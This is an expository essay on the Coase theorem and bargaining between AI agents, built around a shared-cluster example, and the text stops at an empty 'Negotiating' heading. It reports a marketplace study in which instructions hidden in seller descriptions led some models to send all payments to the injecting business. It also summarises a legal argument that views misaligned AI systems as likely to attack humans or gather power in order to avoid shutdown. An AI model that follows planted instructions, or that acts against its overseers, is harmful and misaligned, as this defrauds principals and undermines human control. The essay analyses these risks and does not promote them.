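# Bargaining and conflict resolution among autonomous AI agents

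## The Coase theorem and the conflicts that software agents have

AI agents can settle conflicts over shared resources by bargaining. They make each other offers and pay each other to give way, instead of waiting for an administrator or a central program to decide. An agent here is a software system that pursues goals over many steps with little supervision and can make and accept offers. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose money it spends. The economic case for letting agents resolve these conflicts themselves rests largely on the Coase theorem, which holds that when rights are clear and bargaining costs almost nothing, the parties will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights. Economists have debated the theorem for some sixty years, mostly using examples such as ranchers and polluting factories.

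### Two agents on one cluster

Suppose two companies rent time on the same computing cluster. Agent A works for the first company and has a large job to run. Running it at the peak hour instead of at night is worth 60 to A's principal. Agent B works for the second company and operates a service that answers customers in real time. If A's job runs at the peak hour, it slows B's service, which costs B's principal 100. The unit can be dollars or computing credits, as long as both agents can measure value and pay in it.

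The loss of 100 is an externality, which is a cost or benefit that one party's action imposes on another who did not agree to it. Running the job at the peak hour gains A 60 and loses B 100, so the two companies together are 40 better off if A waits. Economists call an outcome efficient when no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. A peak-hour run is not efficient, because B could pay A 80 to wait and both would be 20 better off.

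Bargaining starts from an entitlement, a recognised right to do something or to be free of something, and this determines whether B has to pay. Suppose the cluster's rules let A run jobs whenever it likes. A will then accept no less than 60 to wait, and B will pay no more than 100. These limits are the agents' reservation prices, the least a seller will accept and the most a buyer will pay. Any price between them benefits both sides, and the gap of 40 is the surplus, the total gain from a deal compared with no deal. At a price of 65, A's principal gets 5 of the surplus and B's gets 35.

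If the rule is reversed and B has the right to an undisturbed service, A has to buy permission. B wants at least 100 for it and A can offer at most 60, so they make no deal and A waits. The cluster runs the same schedule under both rules, but under the first rule B's principal had to pay between 60 and 100. The two companies will therefore care a great deal about who gets the right.

All of this assumed that bargaining was free. Transaction costs are the costs of finding a partner, learning what each side wants, agreeing on terms, and checking and enforcing them. Suppose these costs total 50. If A holds the right, the agents would spend 50 to gain a surplus of 40, so they make no deal and the job runs at the peak hour. If B holds the right, A waits and no deal is needed.

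| Who holds the right | Cost of bargaining | What happens between the agents | A's job | Joint result, compared with A waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B pays A between 60 and 100 | waits | 0 |
| B | 0 | no price suits both | waits | 0 |
| A | 50 | a deal would cost more than it gains | runs at peak | −40 |
| B | 50 | no deal is necessary | waits | 0 |

When bargaining is expensive, the right does the most good if it is held by whoever would otherwise have ended up buying or keeping it. In the last two rows that is B, the party who suffers the harm, but it is not always the harmed party. If A's gain were 140 and everything else stayed the same, the job should run, again by a margin of 40. B's right would prevent it, because A would have to spend 50 to obtain a permission that creates only 40 of value. Assigning the right this way requires some knowledge of the figures, which the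 rule-maker may not have.

### Coase's argument

The reasoning goes back to *The Problem of Social Cost*, in which the economist Ronald Coase (1960) attacked the standard treatment of harmful side effects. That treatment, which followed the economist Arthur Pigou, was to make the owner of a smoky factory liable for the damage, tax the smoke, or move the factory. Coase's first objection was to how this framed the problem, because harm of this kind is reciprocal. Protecting the neighbours from the factory imposes a loss on the factory, so the sensible aim is to avoid the larger loss.

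One of Coase's examples is an English court case of 1879, *Sturges v. Bridgman*. A confectioner had worked two large mortars for decades when a doctor built a consulting room against his kitchen and found that the noise made it impossible to listen to patients' chests. The court granted an injunction against the machinery. Coase argued that both men caused the problem, since the mortars had disturbed nobody until the doctor built there. For him, the economic question was whether the machinery added more to the confectioner's income than it took from the doctor's. Similarly, in the cluster, A's job would not harm a B that ran its own batch work overnight or had paid for separate machines. Calling A the polluter assumes that B has the right to a fast service at noon.

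Coase's example is a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a farmer's land. The first steer destroys one ton of crops a year, the second destroys two more, the third three more and the fourth four more. Crops are worth $1 a ton. If the cattle-raiser is liable for damage, adding the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he is not liable, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to cut the herd from three steers to two, so keeping the third steer means giving up $3, which is as much a cost as paying it. Under either rule, he adds the third steer only if it brings in at least $3 more than its other costs, so the herd ends up the same size.

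Bargaining can also find a remedy that a plain liability rule would miss. Coase imagines a field whose crop sells for $12 and costs $10 to grow, leaving the farmer a profit of $2, while cattle do $3 of damage to it. A liable cattle-raiser would pay anything under $3 to have the field left unplanted, and the farmer would accept anything over $2. If the law ordered compensation and the two never bargained, the farmer would keep planting the crop even though its profit was less than the damage. On the cluster, an easy fix might likewise be for B to move its service to other machines for an hour. An administrator who sees A as the source of the problem could easily overlook that option.

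Coase passed quickly over two difficulties. He wrote that what the farmer receives depends on how shrewdly the two sides bargain, but he did not pursue the point because the split changes only who is richer. He also granted that a cattle-raiser might enlarge the herd just to be paid for shrinking it again, but he treated such manoeuvres as preliminaries that leave the final herd unchanged. That view is generous, because a manoeuvre that uses up real resources is a loss even if the herd ends up the right size, and a quarrel over the split can prevent the deal altogether.

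Later in the article, Coase dropped the assumption of free bargaining, calling it "very unrealistic". People have to find out whom to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Parties will therefore rearrange their rights only when the gain exceeds the cost of these steps. Otherwise the initial right decides what happens, as in the third row of the table. Coase then compared other ways of handling the conflict. A single firm could buy out everyone involved and settle the matter by an internal order, as a company that owned both A and B would schedule the job for the night. A government could regulate, or everybody could put up with the harm. Each of these has its own costs, and Coase thought that only detailed study of how they work in practice could show which to choose in a given case.

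This part of the argument mattered most to Coase. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020), a history of the idea, counts 14 of the article's 44 pages on the result about free bargaining. It describes that result as a convenient fiction, meant to show that Pigouvian remedies were unnecessary in the frictionless world economists then assumed. Coase did not present the result as a theorem; George Stigler, a colleague at Chicago, gave it that name in a 1966 textbook. Anyone who recommends bargaining between agents on the strength of the Coase theorem is therefore relying on the part of the article that Coase considered least important.

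### Two claims under one name

Dozens of versions of the theorem exist, and many contradict each other. Medema sorts them by separating two claims. The efficiency claim is that the parties will bargain their way to an efficient outcome whatever the initial rights. The invariance claim is that they will reach the same outcome, such as the same herd or the same cluster schedule, whatever the initial rights. Versions that make only the efficiency claim are called the weak Coase theorem, and those that make both are called the strong Coase theorem. Coase asserted both claims.

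In the version of the theorem that Medema defends as logically valid, the two claims have different conditions. The outcome is efficient if the parties are rational and transacting costs nothing. For the outcome to be the same under every allocation of rights, two further conditions must hold. No party's budget can stop it from expressing what a thing is worth to it, and preferences must have a mathematical form that rules out wealth effects, which are changes in what a party wants because holding the right has made it richer. The cluster example satisfies these extra conditions only because it stipulates fixed values of 60 and 100 and lets both agents pay whatever they can justify.

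Whether the Coase theorem is true depends on what "transacting costs nothing" means. If it means only that there are no fees, paperwork or delay, the theorem is false, because two parties who can talk for free may still bluff about their reservation prices and walk away from a deal that would have helped both. If it also means that information is free, so that each side knows everything relevant about the other, the theorem is true, but critics complain that it is then a tautology, amounting to the claim that bargaining succeeds whenever nothing prevents it from succeeding. Medema takes this wider reading and replies that every provable theorem is a tautology in that sense. The reply is logically fair, but it leaves someone designing a system of agents with the whole difficulty of meeting the "costless" condition, and a drop in the price of sending messages does not by itself bring agents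 any closer to knowing everything relevant about each other.

A small bargaining cost can also do large damage to the result. When A's choice is all-or-nothing, a cost of 10 would still leave 30 of the surplus, and the deal would go through. But suppose A can throttle its job by degrees, and each further step requires another costly round of negotiation. The agents will stop when the gain from the next step no longer covers the cost of negotiating it. If A starts with the right, they stop with too much load on the cluster, and if B does, with too little, so both claims fail.

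Some economists treat transaction costs like any other cost. On this view, which Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson labelled a "super Coase theorem", rational parties always reach an efficient result, because they stop bargaining when more of it would cost more than it gained. In the third row of the table, running the job at the peak hour would then count as efficient, since stopping it would have cost 50 and saved 40. That is correct if we take A's right as given, but a different rule would have saved the 40 at no cost.

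Medema concludes that the theorem is a benchmark that describes an ideal case, and that no actual policy problem meets its assumptions. It is still useful for finding out which assumption fails in a given conflict and how much worse that failure makes the outcome.

### Why the question arises for software now

Programs have competed for processors for as long as people have shared computers, and operators have mostly handled this with fixed priorities and quotas. Now the programs can haggle on behalf of different principals, with those principals' money. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 trial in which agents for 69 of the company's employees closed 186 deals without human sign-off. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), published on 24 September 2026, reports on a later, more controlled market. Employees in six offices each offered a book, chatted briefly with Claude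 about their taste in reading, and sent an agent to trade for them. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. An agent in A's position may similarly not know that the peak hour is worth 60.

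Commercial versions are appearing too. In *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, Ramesh (June 2026) reported on a blockchain network where agents settle tiny payments and build lasting reputations without human involvement. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a large, unplanned economy of agents to emerge, closely connected to the human one, with agents trading too fast for people to oversee directly. If they are right, people will bear the losses from the agents' failed bargains.

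The hope that agents will do better than ranchers rests on reducing the bargaining cost of 50. If it fell to 1, the deal in the third row would go through. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that agents will sharply reduce the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but will also add frictions such as congestion. However, lower bargaining costs do not settle who owns what. The employees in Anthropic's two markets clearly owned the belongings they traded, but on a shared cluster it may be unclear who is entitled to an uncongested peak hour.

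Medema packs most of what the theorem needs into the phrase "zero transaction costs". Unpacked for two agents, the conditions are these:

- Both agents know who holds which right, and the holder can sell it.
- Finding each other, negotiating and checking compliance cost next to nothing.
- Each agent knows what the outcome is worth to its own principal and to the other side.
- Each agent accepts a deal that leaves its principal better off, and does not hold it up for a larger share or spend resources on threats.
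- Agreements bind, so that a payment made now buys the promised behaviour later.
- Everyone whom the action affects takes part in the bargain, and nobody can enjoy its benefits without paying.
- For the invariance claim only: holding the right does not change what a principal wants, and no budget is too small to express what a thing is worth.

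## Who holds which right before bargaining starts

The first of these conditions, that both agents know who holds which right, can easily fail on a shared cluster. Suppose A's company signed a contract that lets it submit jobs at any hour, while B's company signed one that promises fast responses all day. Each contract is clear by itself, but neither covers what happens when A's jobs slow B's responses. A expects to be paid at least 60 for waiting, and B expects at least 100 for tolerating the slowdown. Neither makes an offer, because each believes the other should pay.

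The result then depends on what each agent can do without the other's agreement. A can submit the job, but B may be able to flood the queue first so that it never starts. The lawyers Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, called this condition "might makes right" and held that a legal system must first end it by deciding which side to favour. Someone must also enforce the decision. In their example, if Taney owns a cabbage patch and the bigger Marshall wants a cabbage, Marshall will get it unless the state steps in. Making the cabbages common property does not help, because Taney would still need the state to get his share. Enforcement is easy on a cluster, where the scheduling software can reject any job that lacks permission, but someone must first decide which jobs need permission.

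Agents can still reach a deal over an unclear right if they agree on each side's chances of winning it. Suppose an administrator will rule on the two contracts before the peak hour, and both agents expect that if A wins, B will pay it 80 to wait. If both put A's chances at 50%, A's claim is worth 40, and B can buy it at that price without a ruling. But if each agent is 90% sure of winning, A values its claim at 72 and B values it at 8, so no settlement suits both unless the dispute would cost them at least 64 between them. Agents are likely to disagree in this way when each has read only its own principal's contract.

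### Consent or a set price

After deciding who holds a right, we must still decide how to protect it. Under what Calabresi and Melamed call a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, another party may take or destroy the right without consent if it pays a price set by a court or another outsider. Two possible holders and two kinds of protection make four rules. Writers on pollution had already discussed three of them. Calabresi and Melamed added the fourth, shown in the last row below, which lets the victim stop the polluter by paying a price set by an outsider.

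| Who holds the right, and how | What the other agent may do | Result if negotiating costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| B, property rule | A may run at the peak hour only if B consents | A waits |
| B, liability rule, price 100 | A may run at the peak hour if it pays B 100 | A waits, since the hour is worth only 60 to it |
| A, property rule | B may stop the job only if A consents | the job runs, for a joint loss of 40 |
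| A, liability rule, price 60 | B may stop the job if it pays A 60 | B pays and A waits |

The third and fourth rows show the advantage of a liability rule, which is that a set price gets the job moved without haggling. The second row would also show this if A's gain were 140 instead of 60, because A would then pay B 100 and run the job. The rule-maker needs to estimate only the holder's loss, because the other agent knows its own figure and can compare it with the price.

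That estimate may be badly wrong. Suppose the cluster sets B's compensation at 40. A runs the job, pays 40 and keeps 20. B is still 60 short, so the two companies together lose 40. If bargaining costs little, they can avoid this loss, since B would pay up to 60 to keep A away and A would accept anything over 20. If bargaining costs too much, they can't. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a landowner who says his plot is worth $12,000 to him when his neighbours sold identical ones for $10,000. He may be holding out for more money, or he may love the place, and no official can tell which. Similarly, a cluster's logs would record how many milliseconds B's customers waited, but not how much money the delay cost B's company.

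Low penalties cause a related problem. If the cluster bills A only 40 for running without permission, A can treat the penalty as a price and run without B's consent, which the right was supposed to require. Calabresi and Melamed explain that criminal penalties for theft have to exceed the value of the goods because a thief who only had to pay for what he took could turn everyone's property rule into a liability rule. Whoever sets fines in a marketplace for agents has to decide whether each fine is a price or a deterrent, since agents that optimise for their principals will notice the difference.

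Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost of a conflict on the party that can avoid it most cheaply or, if nobody knows which party that is, on the one that can most cheaply correct a mistake by bargaining. On the cluster, this probably favours giving the right to B, because A can find B more easily than B can find A. A knows when it is about to submit a large job, while B sees only a slow hour and may not know which of 300 jobs caused it. When bargaining is expensive whichever party starts it and the rule-maker is unsure who should hold the right, Calabresi and Melamed turn to liability rules.

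Calabresi and Melamed also discuss rights that the holder may not sell, often because a sale would hurt outsiders. For example, a cluster's operator might forbid agents to sell capacity reserved for security updates. A rule-maker can also give both agents shares in the same right, which weakens each agent's reason to exaggerate.

### Why the starting point can change the result

The invariance claim fails when there are wealth effects or tight budgets. Calabresi and Melamed illustrate wealth effects with two neighbours, one who likes noise and one who likes silence. A right to make noise leaves the noisy neighbour richer and the quiet one poorer than a right to silence would, so the two rules can lead to different amounts of noise even if bargaining costs nothing. Each amount is efficient given the distribution of wealth under its rule.

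Suppose B, on the cluster, runs a hospital's booking line. The hospital values the harm from the slowdown at 100 but has only 50 to spend. If A holds the right, B cannot pay A's minimum of 60, so the job runs. If B holds it, B refuses A's best offer of 60, so the job waits. The schedule now depends on who holds the right, although no trade the parties could afford would improve either result. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier's essay in favour of letting personal agents negotiate over noise, traffic and pollution, gives the harsher example of a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now. For this reason, Krier calls the initial allocation a constitutional choice and leaves changes in it to democratic politics.

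With software agents, a wealth effect can appear even when nobody is poor. A company worth billions may cap its agent's spending at 50 for fear of fraud or bugs, and in this negotiation the cap has the same effect as the hospital's empty budget. The company may not realise that the cap also determines who gets the peak hour.

Early laboratory tests of the theorem looked encouraging. In *The Coase Theorem: Some Experimental Tests*, Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer (1982) had students bargain over a list of outcomes that paid them different sums. A coin toss made one student the controller, who could choose an outcome alone if the two failed to agree. In the best-known version, the controller could get $12 by choosing alone, while a pair that agreed could earn $14 in total and divide it as they liked. They also varied how much the students knew about each other's payments and ran groups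 of three. Most groups chose the outcome with the highest total payment, as the theorem predicts.

The split was odder, because controllers commonly accepted $7, half of the $14, when they could have had $12 without anyone's help. Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee objected in 1985 that the theorem also requires a deal to leave the controller no worse off than acting alone, so the experiment had confirmed only half of it. They suggested altruism as an explanation. In a follow-up, Hoffman and Spitzer had students win the controller's role in a simple game and told the winners that they had earned it, and these controllers kept more. The first controllers, chosen by coin toss, apparently did not feel they had much of a right to the larger share. If A behaved like them, it would accept 50 for waiting, half of what the hour is worth to B, when running the job would have been worth 60. Its principal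 would be 10 worse off and could reasonably object.

People can also value a right more highly once they hold it, which the Coase theorem does not allow for. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave coffee mugs to a random half of their subjects and opened a market. Because the mugs were assigned at random, about half of them should have changed hands. In one series of markets with 22 mugs, that meant 11 trades, but each round produced between one and four. The same subjects readily traded tokens redeemable for fixed sums, so transaction costs could not explain the missing sales. In another experiment, the median owner wanted $5.75 for a mug and the median buyer offered $2.25.

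This gap between what people ask for a thing they hold and what they would pay to get it is called the endowment effect. It could be partly a wealth effect, since owners had received a free mug while buyers had to spend their own money. To check, Kahneman and colleagues added a group of choosers, who could have either a mug or a sum of money. Choosers and owners faced the same final choice between a mug and cash, yet the median owner asked for $7.12 and the median chooser accepted $3.12. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) therefore lists having no endowment effect among the theorem's key assumptions, meaning that people must behave the same whether or not they hold the right.

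Krier leaves open whether an agent should copy this attachment or correct it. The token markets suggest part of an answer. A peak hour on a cluster is much more like a token than a mug, because a company wants it for what it earns. If A's principal would pay 60 for the hour but tells A to demand 130 for giving it up, A should question the instruction, since following it would prevent a deal worth 40. A person's own possessions are different. Someone who wants $7 for a mug may miss it, and an agent that sells it for $4 because the owner would not have paid more than $3 has imposed its own idea of consistency on someone else's property. Before it starts bargaining, an agent can at least ask its principal for both a buying price and a selling price, and ask about any large gap between them.

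### Agents that have to learn what a deal is worth

In all these examples, A and B know their own figures. Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, asked whether the theorem still holds when the parties have to learn those figures by trial and error. In their model, two players each pick one action from a fixed list in each of many rounds. The reward of the upstream player (A in the cluster example) depends only on its own action. The reward of the downstream player (B) depends on both actions, which is the externality. Rewards vary at random around averages that neither player knows at the start.

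Regret measures how much less a player earns over all the rounds than the best choices would have earned. A player has learned well if its regret per round shrinks towards zero. Without payments, an A that learns well discovers that the peak hour is best for itself and chooses it more and more often. The two companies jointly lose 40 each time, so over T rounds the joint loss approaches 40 × T, even if B also learns to respond as well as it can. Better learning by A does not prevent this loss, because A is learning what is best for itself rather than for the pair. Scheid and colleagues prove more generally that if the upstream player learns its own best action and that action is not part of the best joint outcome, the joint loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

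They then let the downstream player attach a payment to one of the upstream player's actions. The smallest payment that will make the upstream player choose action *a* is

τ*(a) = max v(a′) − v(a),

where v is the upstream player's average reward and the maximum runs over all of its actions a′. In words, B must make up the difference between A's favourite action and the one B wants. For waiting, that is 60 − 0 = 60. B does not know this figure, so it searches. It offers 50 for a batch of nights, and A mostly runs the job anyway. It offers 75, and A mostly waits. It tries 62.5, then 56.25, and closes in on 60. B repeats the search for each action A could take, adds a small margin to every price, and then uses a standard learning algorithm to find the combination of actions that is best for B after paying A.

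Scheid and colleagues prove that with this method, which they call BELGIC, the joint loss per round shrinks to zero if A also uses a suitable learning algorithm. With a common choice of algorithm for A, the upper bound on B's total regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the bound on regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. In a simulation of two firms with ten production levels, the upstream firm's own best level was 5, but payments moved its choices to 8, the joint best. The simulation ran for five million rounds, which would take more than 13,000 years for agents running nightly jobs but about two months for agents that dealt with each other every second.

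In both games the upstream player is free to do as it likes, but in the second the downstream player can pay it. The theorem therefore shows the value of payments between learners, a narrower result than "without property rights", Scheid and colleagues' phrase for the first game, suggests. It does not cover two agents who both claim the peak hour. B ends up paying barely more than 60, so the side that makes the offers collects nearly the whole surplus.

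The method also assumes that A does not pass up profitable offers for long. Otherwise, A could turn down 75 for weeks to convince B that its price was 90. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, reports from later work that without some restriction on how the paid player responds, the payer's total loss must keep growing in proportion to time. Helou also extends the method to cases where an action changes later conditions, as when A's job leaves a backlog that slows B's service the next morning. There too, the payer must first learn which payments work, and the guarantee depends on the paid player responding reasonably to them.

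### Who owns what an agent holds

When B pays A 80 to wait, the money belongs to A's company. As Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, AI systems are legally property and cannot themselves own property or make enforceable contracts. Someone who makes a deal with an AI system acting for itself can break it without penalty, and the system's owner can take whatever the system earns. These limits are not a problem for A and B as long as their companies stand behind the deals. Salib and Goldstein focus instead on systems that are at least as capable as people and pursue long-term goals their owners do not share. They argue that the law should give such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as it already does for corporations.

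Their reason is human safety, and they make the case with a simple game. If humans and an AI system leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If one attacks and the other does not, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with less than if they had left each other alone. Threatening to punish the system adds little deterrence, because a system with unwanted goals already expects its owner to shut it down.

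Salib and Goldstein also don't think that a bare right to exist would solve the problem. Humans would lose about as much from such a right as the AI system gains, so they would be tempted to withdraw it later. Whether the right can keep the peace also depends on the payoffs. Humans must give up more than 1,000 and still have more than 3,000 left. That is possible if dominating an unresisting system brings them 5,000, but not if it brings 3,999.

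Trade, in contrast, makes both sides richer. In the version with contracts, each exchange gives each side 3, because a court will make a side that cheats pay. After 1,667 exchanges, a side has earned more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. The other two rights support the contracts. Without property rights, an AI system could not keep what it earned, and without protection from deliberate damage, any offer to it would resemble a threat. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since the winner of a war would face no court. Salib and Goldstein instead rely on a long series of ordinary deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. They would not give AI systems comprehensive privacy rights or a right to copy themselves.

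The figure of 1,667 assumes that a later gain counts as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more exchanges, but that is true only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the last, the expected total from trading is 3,000, less than the 5,000 from attacking. In their game, trading yields more than attacking only if that chance is below 0.06%. Even then, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, as they acknowledge, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. They hope that granting the rights would signal peaceful intentions.

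One objection is that as AI systems improve, human work might lose its value and leave people with nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that, because of comparative advantage, a system that is better at everything still gains by leaving some tasks to humans if its own time is worth more elsewhere. They concede that this fails if the system's scarcest input is something humans need to live, such as energy. Others may doubt that law matters between parties this powerful, since each will do whatever serves its interests. Salib and Goldstein respond that companies, judges and police do follow the law, and that no AI company is likely to open a bank account for an obsolete model unless the law requires it.

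The most serious worry is that AI systems would use their earnings to become strong enough to win a conflict. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, including bans on buying weapons or political influence and on self-improvement without human oversight. Penalties would be far larger than the immediate harm. They also argue that rights make a difference only for moderately powerful systems. Such systems would attack if they had no rights, but they still have something to lose in a conflict and something to gain from trade. They think that, with or without rights, weaker systems would stay harmless and much stronger ones would attack.

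This claim supports their advice to grant the rights too early if there is any doubt about the timing, but it is partly true by definition. The obvious counterexample would be a weak system that needed only money to become dangerous. Salib and Goldstein reply that such a system was probably never weak, because it could also have got resources by persuading people to help it. A government deciding whether to let a particular system open an account would still need to know which kind it was dealing with.

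## What agents save in transaction costs, and what still costs

A bargain also requires that finding a partner, negotiating and checking compliance cost little. When A held the right to the peak hour, bargaining costs of 50 outweighed the surplus of 40, so the job ran and slowed B's service. Suppose B spends 15 of that 50 on staff time to find out which of 300 jobs is slowing its service. The two companies then spend 10 working out what the hour is worth to each of them, 20 haggling, and 5 checking afterwards that A kept its word. Agents need to cut these costs by only a little more than 10 for the deal to go through.

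Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to cut transaction costs substantially. They build on Coase's 1937 argument that the cost of using markets shapes how firms organise themselves. Much of that cost is human labour, which an agent could replace for very little per task. They also note that nobody wants an agent's work for its own sake. People will use an agent if it decides better than they do, or if it decides about as well or even a little worse but saves them a lot of effort. Wide use of agents would therefore not prove that they make good deals.

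### Finding a partner

An agent can ask hundreds of sellers for quotes at once and keep looking for weeks. On the cluster, B's agent could message the owners of all 300 jobs, ask when each job ran, and compare the answers with B's slow hours. This might cut the search cost from 15 to 1.

Sellers may respond by making their prices harder to compare. Price differences between shops largely survived the internet, although many economists had expected them to disappear once buyers could check every shop in seconds. Shahidi and colleagues suggest this is partly because people give up more by spending an hour comparing shops as they become more productive. Agents would remove that obstacle, but Shahidi and colleagues also expect firms to respond to capable agents with more sophisticated ways of obscuring prices. They still name this as a risk in the current summary of their chapter, last updated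 in August 2026.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents search in a simulated market built at Microsoft, where assistant agents shop for customers and service agents sell for restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. An order that lacks any of these is worth nothing to the customer. A complete order is worth twice the average price of the items, and the customer gains that value minus the price paid. The total gain across all customers can then be compared with the best possible total.

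In one version, the assistant received the three best-matching businesses and only had to question them and choose. Agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. In a more realistic version, the assistant had to write its own search queries and page through the results ten at a time. The total was lower, but the commercial models still beat a rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu, ignoring the extras. So the agents were good at getting information from sellers but lost more of the possible gain in finding the right ones to ask.

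Longer lists of search results left customers worse off. In the market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, Bansal and colleagues raised the number of results from 3 to 100. Customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better.

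Haste may be part of the explanation. When three offers arrived one after another, the assistants accepted the first between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though it was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. Taking the first offer is no mistake if the offers are equally good, so these rates alone don't show how much customers lose. They are consistent with the harm from longer lists, because an assistant that writes to more unsuitable sellers is more likely to get an unsuitable offer first. B's agent could make the same error if it asked all 300 owners to name a price. A small job's agent might reply first and offer to move for 70, and B would pay for a change that hardly speeds up its service.

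An agent that searches widely also reads more false claims. Some businesses in the simulation advertised invented awards, made-up customer numbers or alarming claims about their competitors, and others hid instructions to the assistant in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the business that wrote them.

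The newest models in these tests, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old, so the effects may differ in size for current agents. Agents traded well in Anthropic's more recent Project Swap, but swapping books among colleagues is a poor test of whether an agent can pick one good seller out of 300.

### Congestion and lost signals

Making messages easy to send saves the sender effort but can burden everyone else. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. Suppose 100 people apply for 100 jobs and each sends five applications, so the average employer reads five. If agents let everyone send 50, the average employer has to read 50, and there are still only 100 jobs. Each applicant acts sensibly, since sending fewer than the others would lower their own chances, but the flood of applications is an externality that falls on employers.

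Employers could also judge an applicant's interest by the effort put into applying. Someone who spent an evening on a letter to one firm probably wanted to work there, because a person with only a passing interest would not have bothered. When an agent can write an equally careful letter in seconds, employers can no longer judge interest from the letter and must find another way. Saving applicants this effort therefore creates more work for employers.

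Conflicts on a cluster are less exposed to this problem because services can offer to pay each other. Suppose a request to move a job used to take an engineer's time worth 20. B, which loses 100, would send one, but a service that loses only 2 would not, so A could take any request seriously. With agents, both services send requests, but B can attach an offer of 80, which the other service would not match. The offer shows A how much the move matters to B. Job applicants usually can't pay for an interview, so they rely more on effort as a signal.

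Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to deliberately restore some of the transaction costs that agents remove, for example by charging for each post or limiting the number of listings. They call this logic Pigouvian, so markets of bargaining agents may need the kind of charge that Coase criticised. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic, already lets website owners charge software for reading their pages. A fee wastes less than an evening spent writing letters, because somebody receives the money, but it is a cruder signal of interest. Ten dollars per application would deter an unemployed applicant far more than a rich one.

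Limits on each sender work only if one sender can't pose as many. Platforms can require a log-in, but a banned user can open another account. Stronger systems try to prove that each account belongs to a different person, in one case by scanning irises, but they would need mass adoption to change much. Identity checks were a minor expense in many markets when each message took a person's time, and agents make them a larger one.

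### Learning what the principal wants

An agent that finds the right partner still needs to know what to ask for. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two ways this can go wrong. The principal may be unable to state all their wishes (nobody could rank every film on Netflix, for example), or the agent may misunderstand the wishes they do state. Both problems grow with the number of things the principal cares about. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer also cares about the commute, the schools, the layout and much else. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of understanding each wish correctly and its errors are independent. It would get two wishes both right 90% of the time, but 20 wishes all right only 36% of the time.

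In Anthropic's Project Deal, the company's AI model, Claude, interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, their prices and their preferred negotiating style. Each employee had a budget of $100. Anthropic then ran four parallel markets with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and participants did not know which it was until they had answered a survey about all four.

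One employee's agent could not check with him before buying, and it bought a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The snowboard suited his taste very well, but the agent evidently had no information that he needed only one.

Project Swap measured how well agents knew their principals' preferences. Each employee ranked ten books, which make 45 pairs, and Anthropic reports a 61% match, so an agent put about 27 pairs in the right order. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it probably is. But an agent that gets the other 18 or so pairs wrong can trade flawlessly and still get its principal the wrong book.

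The agents also had to guess how much their principals cared about other people. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story, some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books ranked lower on their principals' lists so that everyone would get one. Many employees would approve of that among colleagues, but a company would not approve of its agent doing the same for a competitor on the cluster.

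Mistakes like these can leave the parties worse off than if they had made no deal. Suppose a deadline has raised the value of A's peak hour from 60 to 140, and nobody has told A's agent. B offers 80 for the hour and the agent accepts. B gains 20 and A's company loses 60, a combined loss of 40. Such errors become more likely when negotiation takes little effort, because agents can close deals that would once have been too much trouble.

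The obvious remedy is for the agent to ask its principal, but this takes the principal's time. If both parties in Project Deal had spent two minutes approving each of the 186 deals, the approvals would have taken more than 12 hours, slightly more than all the interviews together. An agent should ask when the expected loss from a mistake exceeds the cost of the question. Suppose a question costs A's staff 2 and there is a 10% chance that the hour is worth 140. Selling it for 80 without asking then has an expected loss of 6, so the agent should ask. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is 1.8 and the agent should go ahead. To apply this rule, the agent must know how likely it is to be wrong. Shahidi and colleagues consider when to act and when to defer a central problem in designing agents, and 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic is weighing how often agents should check back with their users.

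### Negotiating

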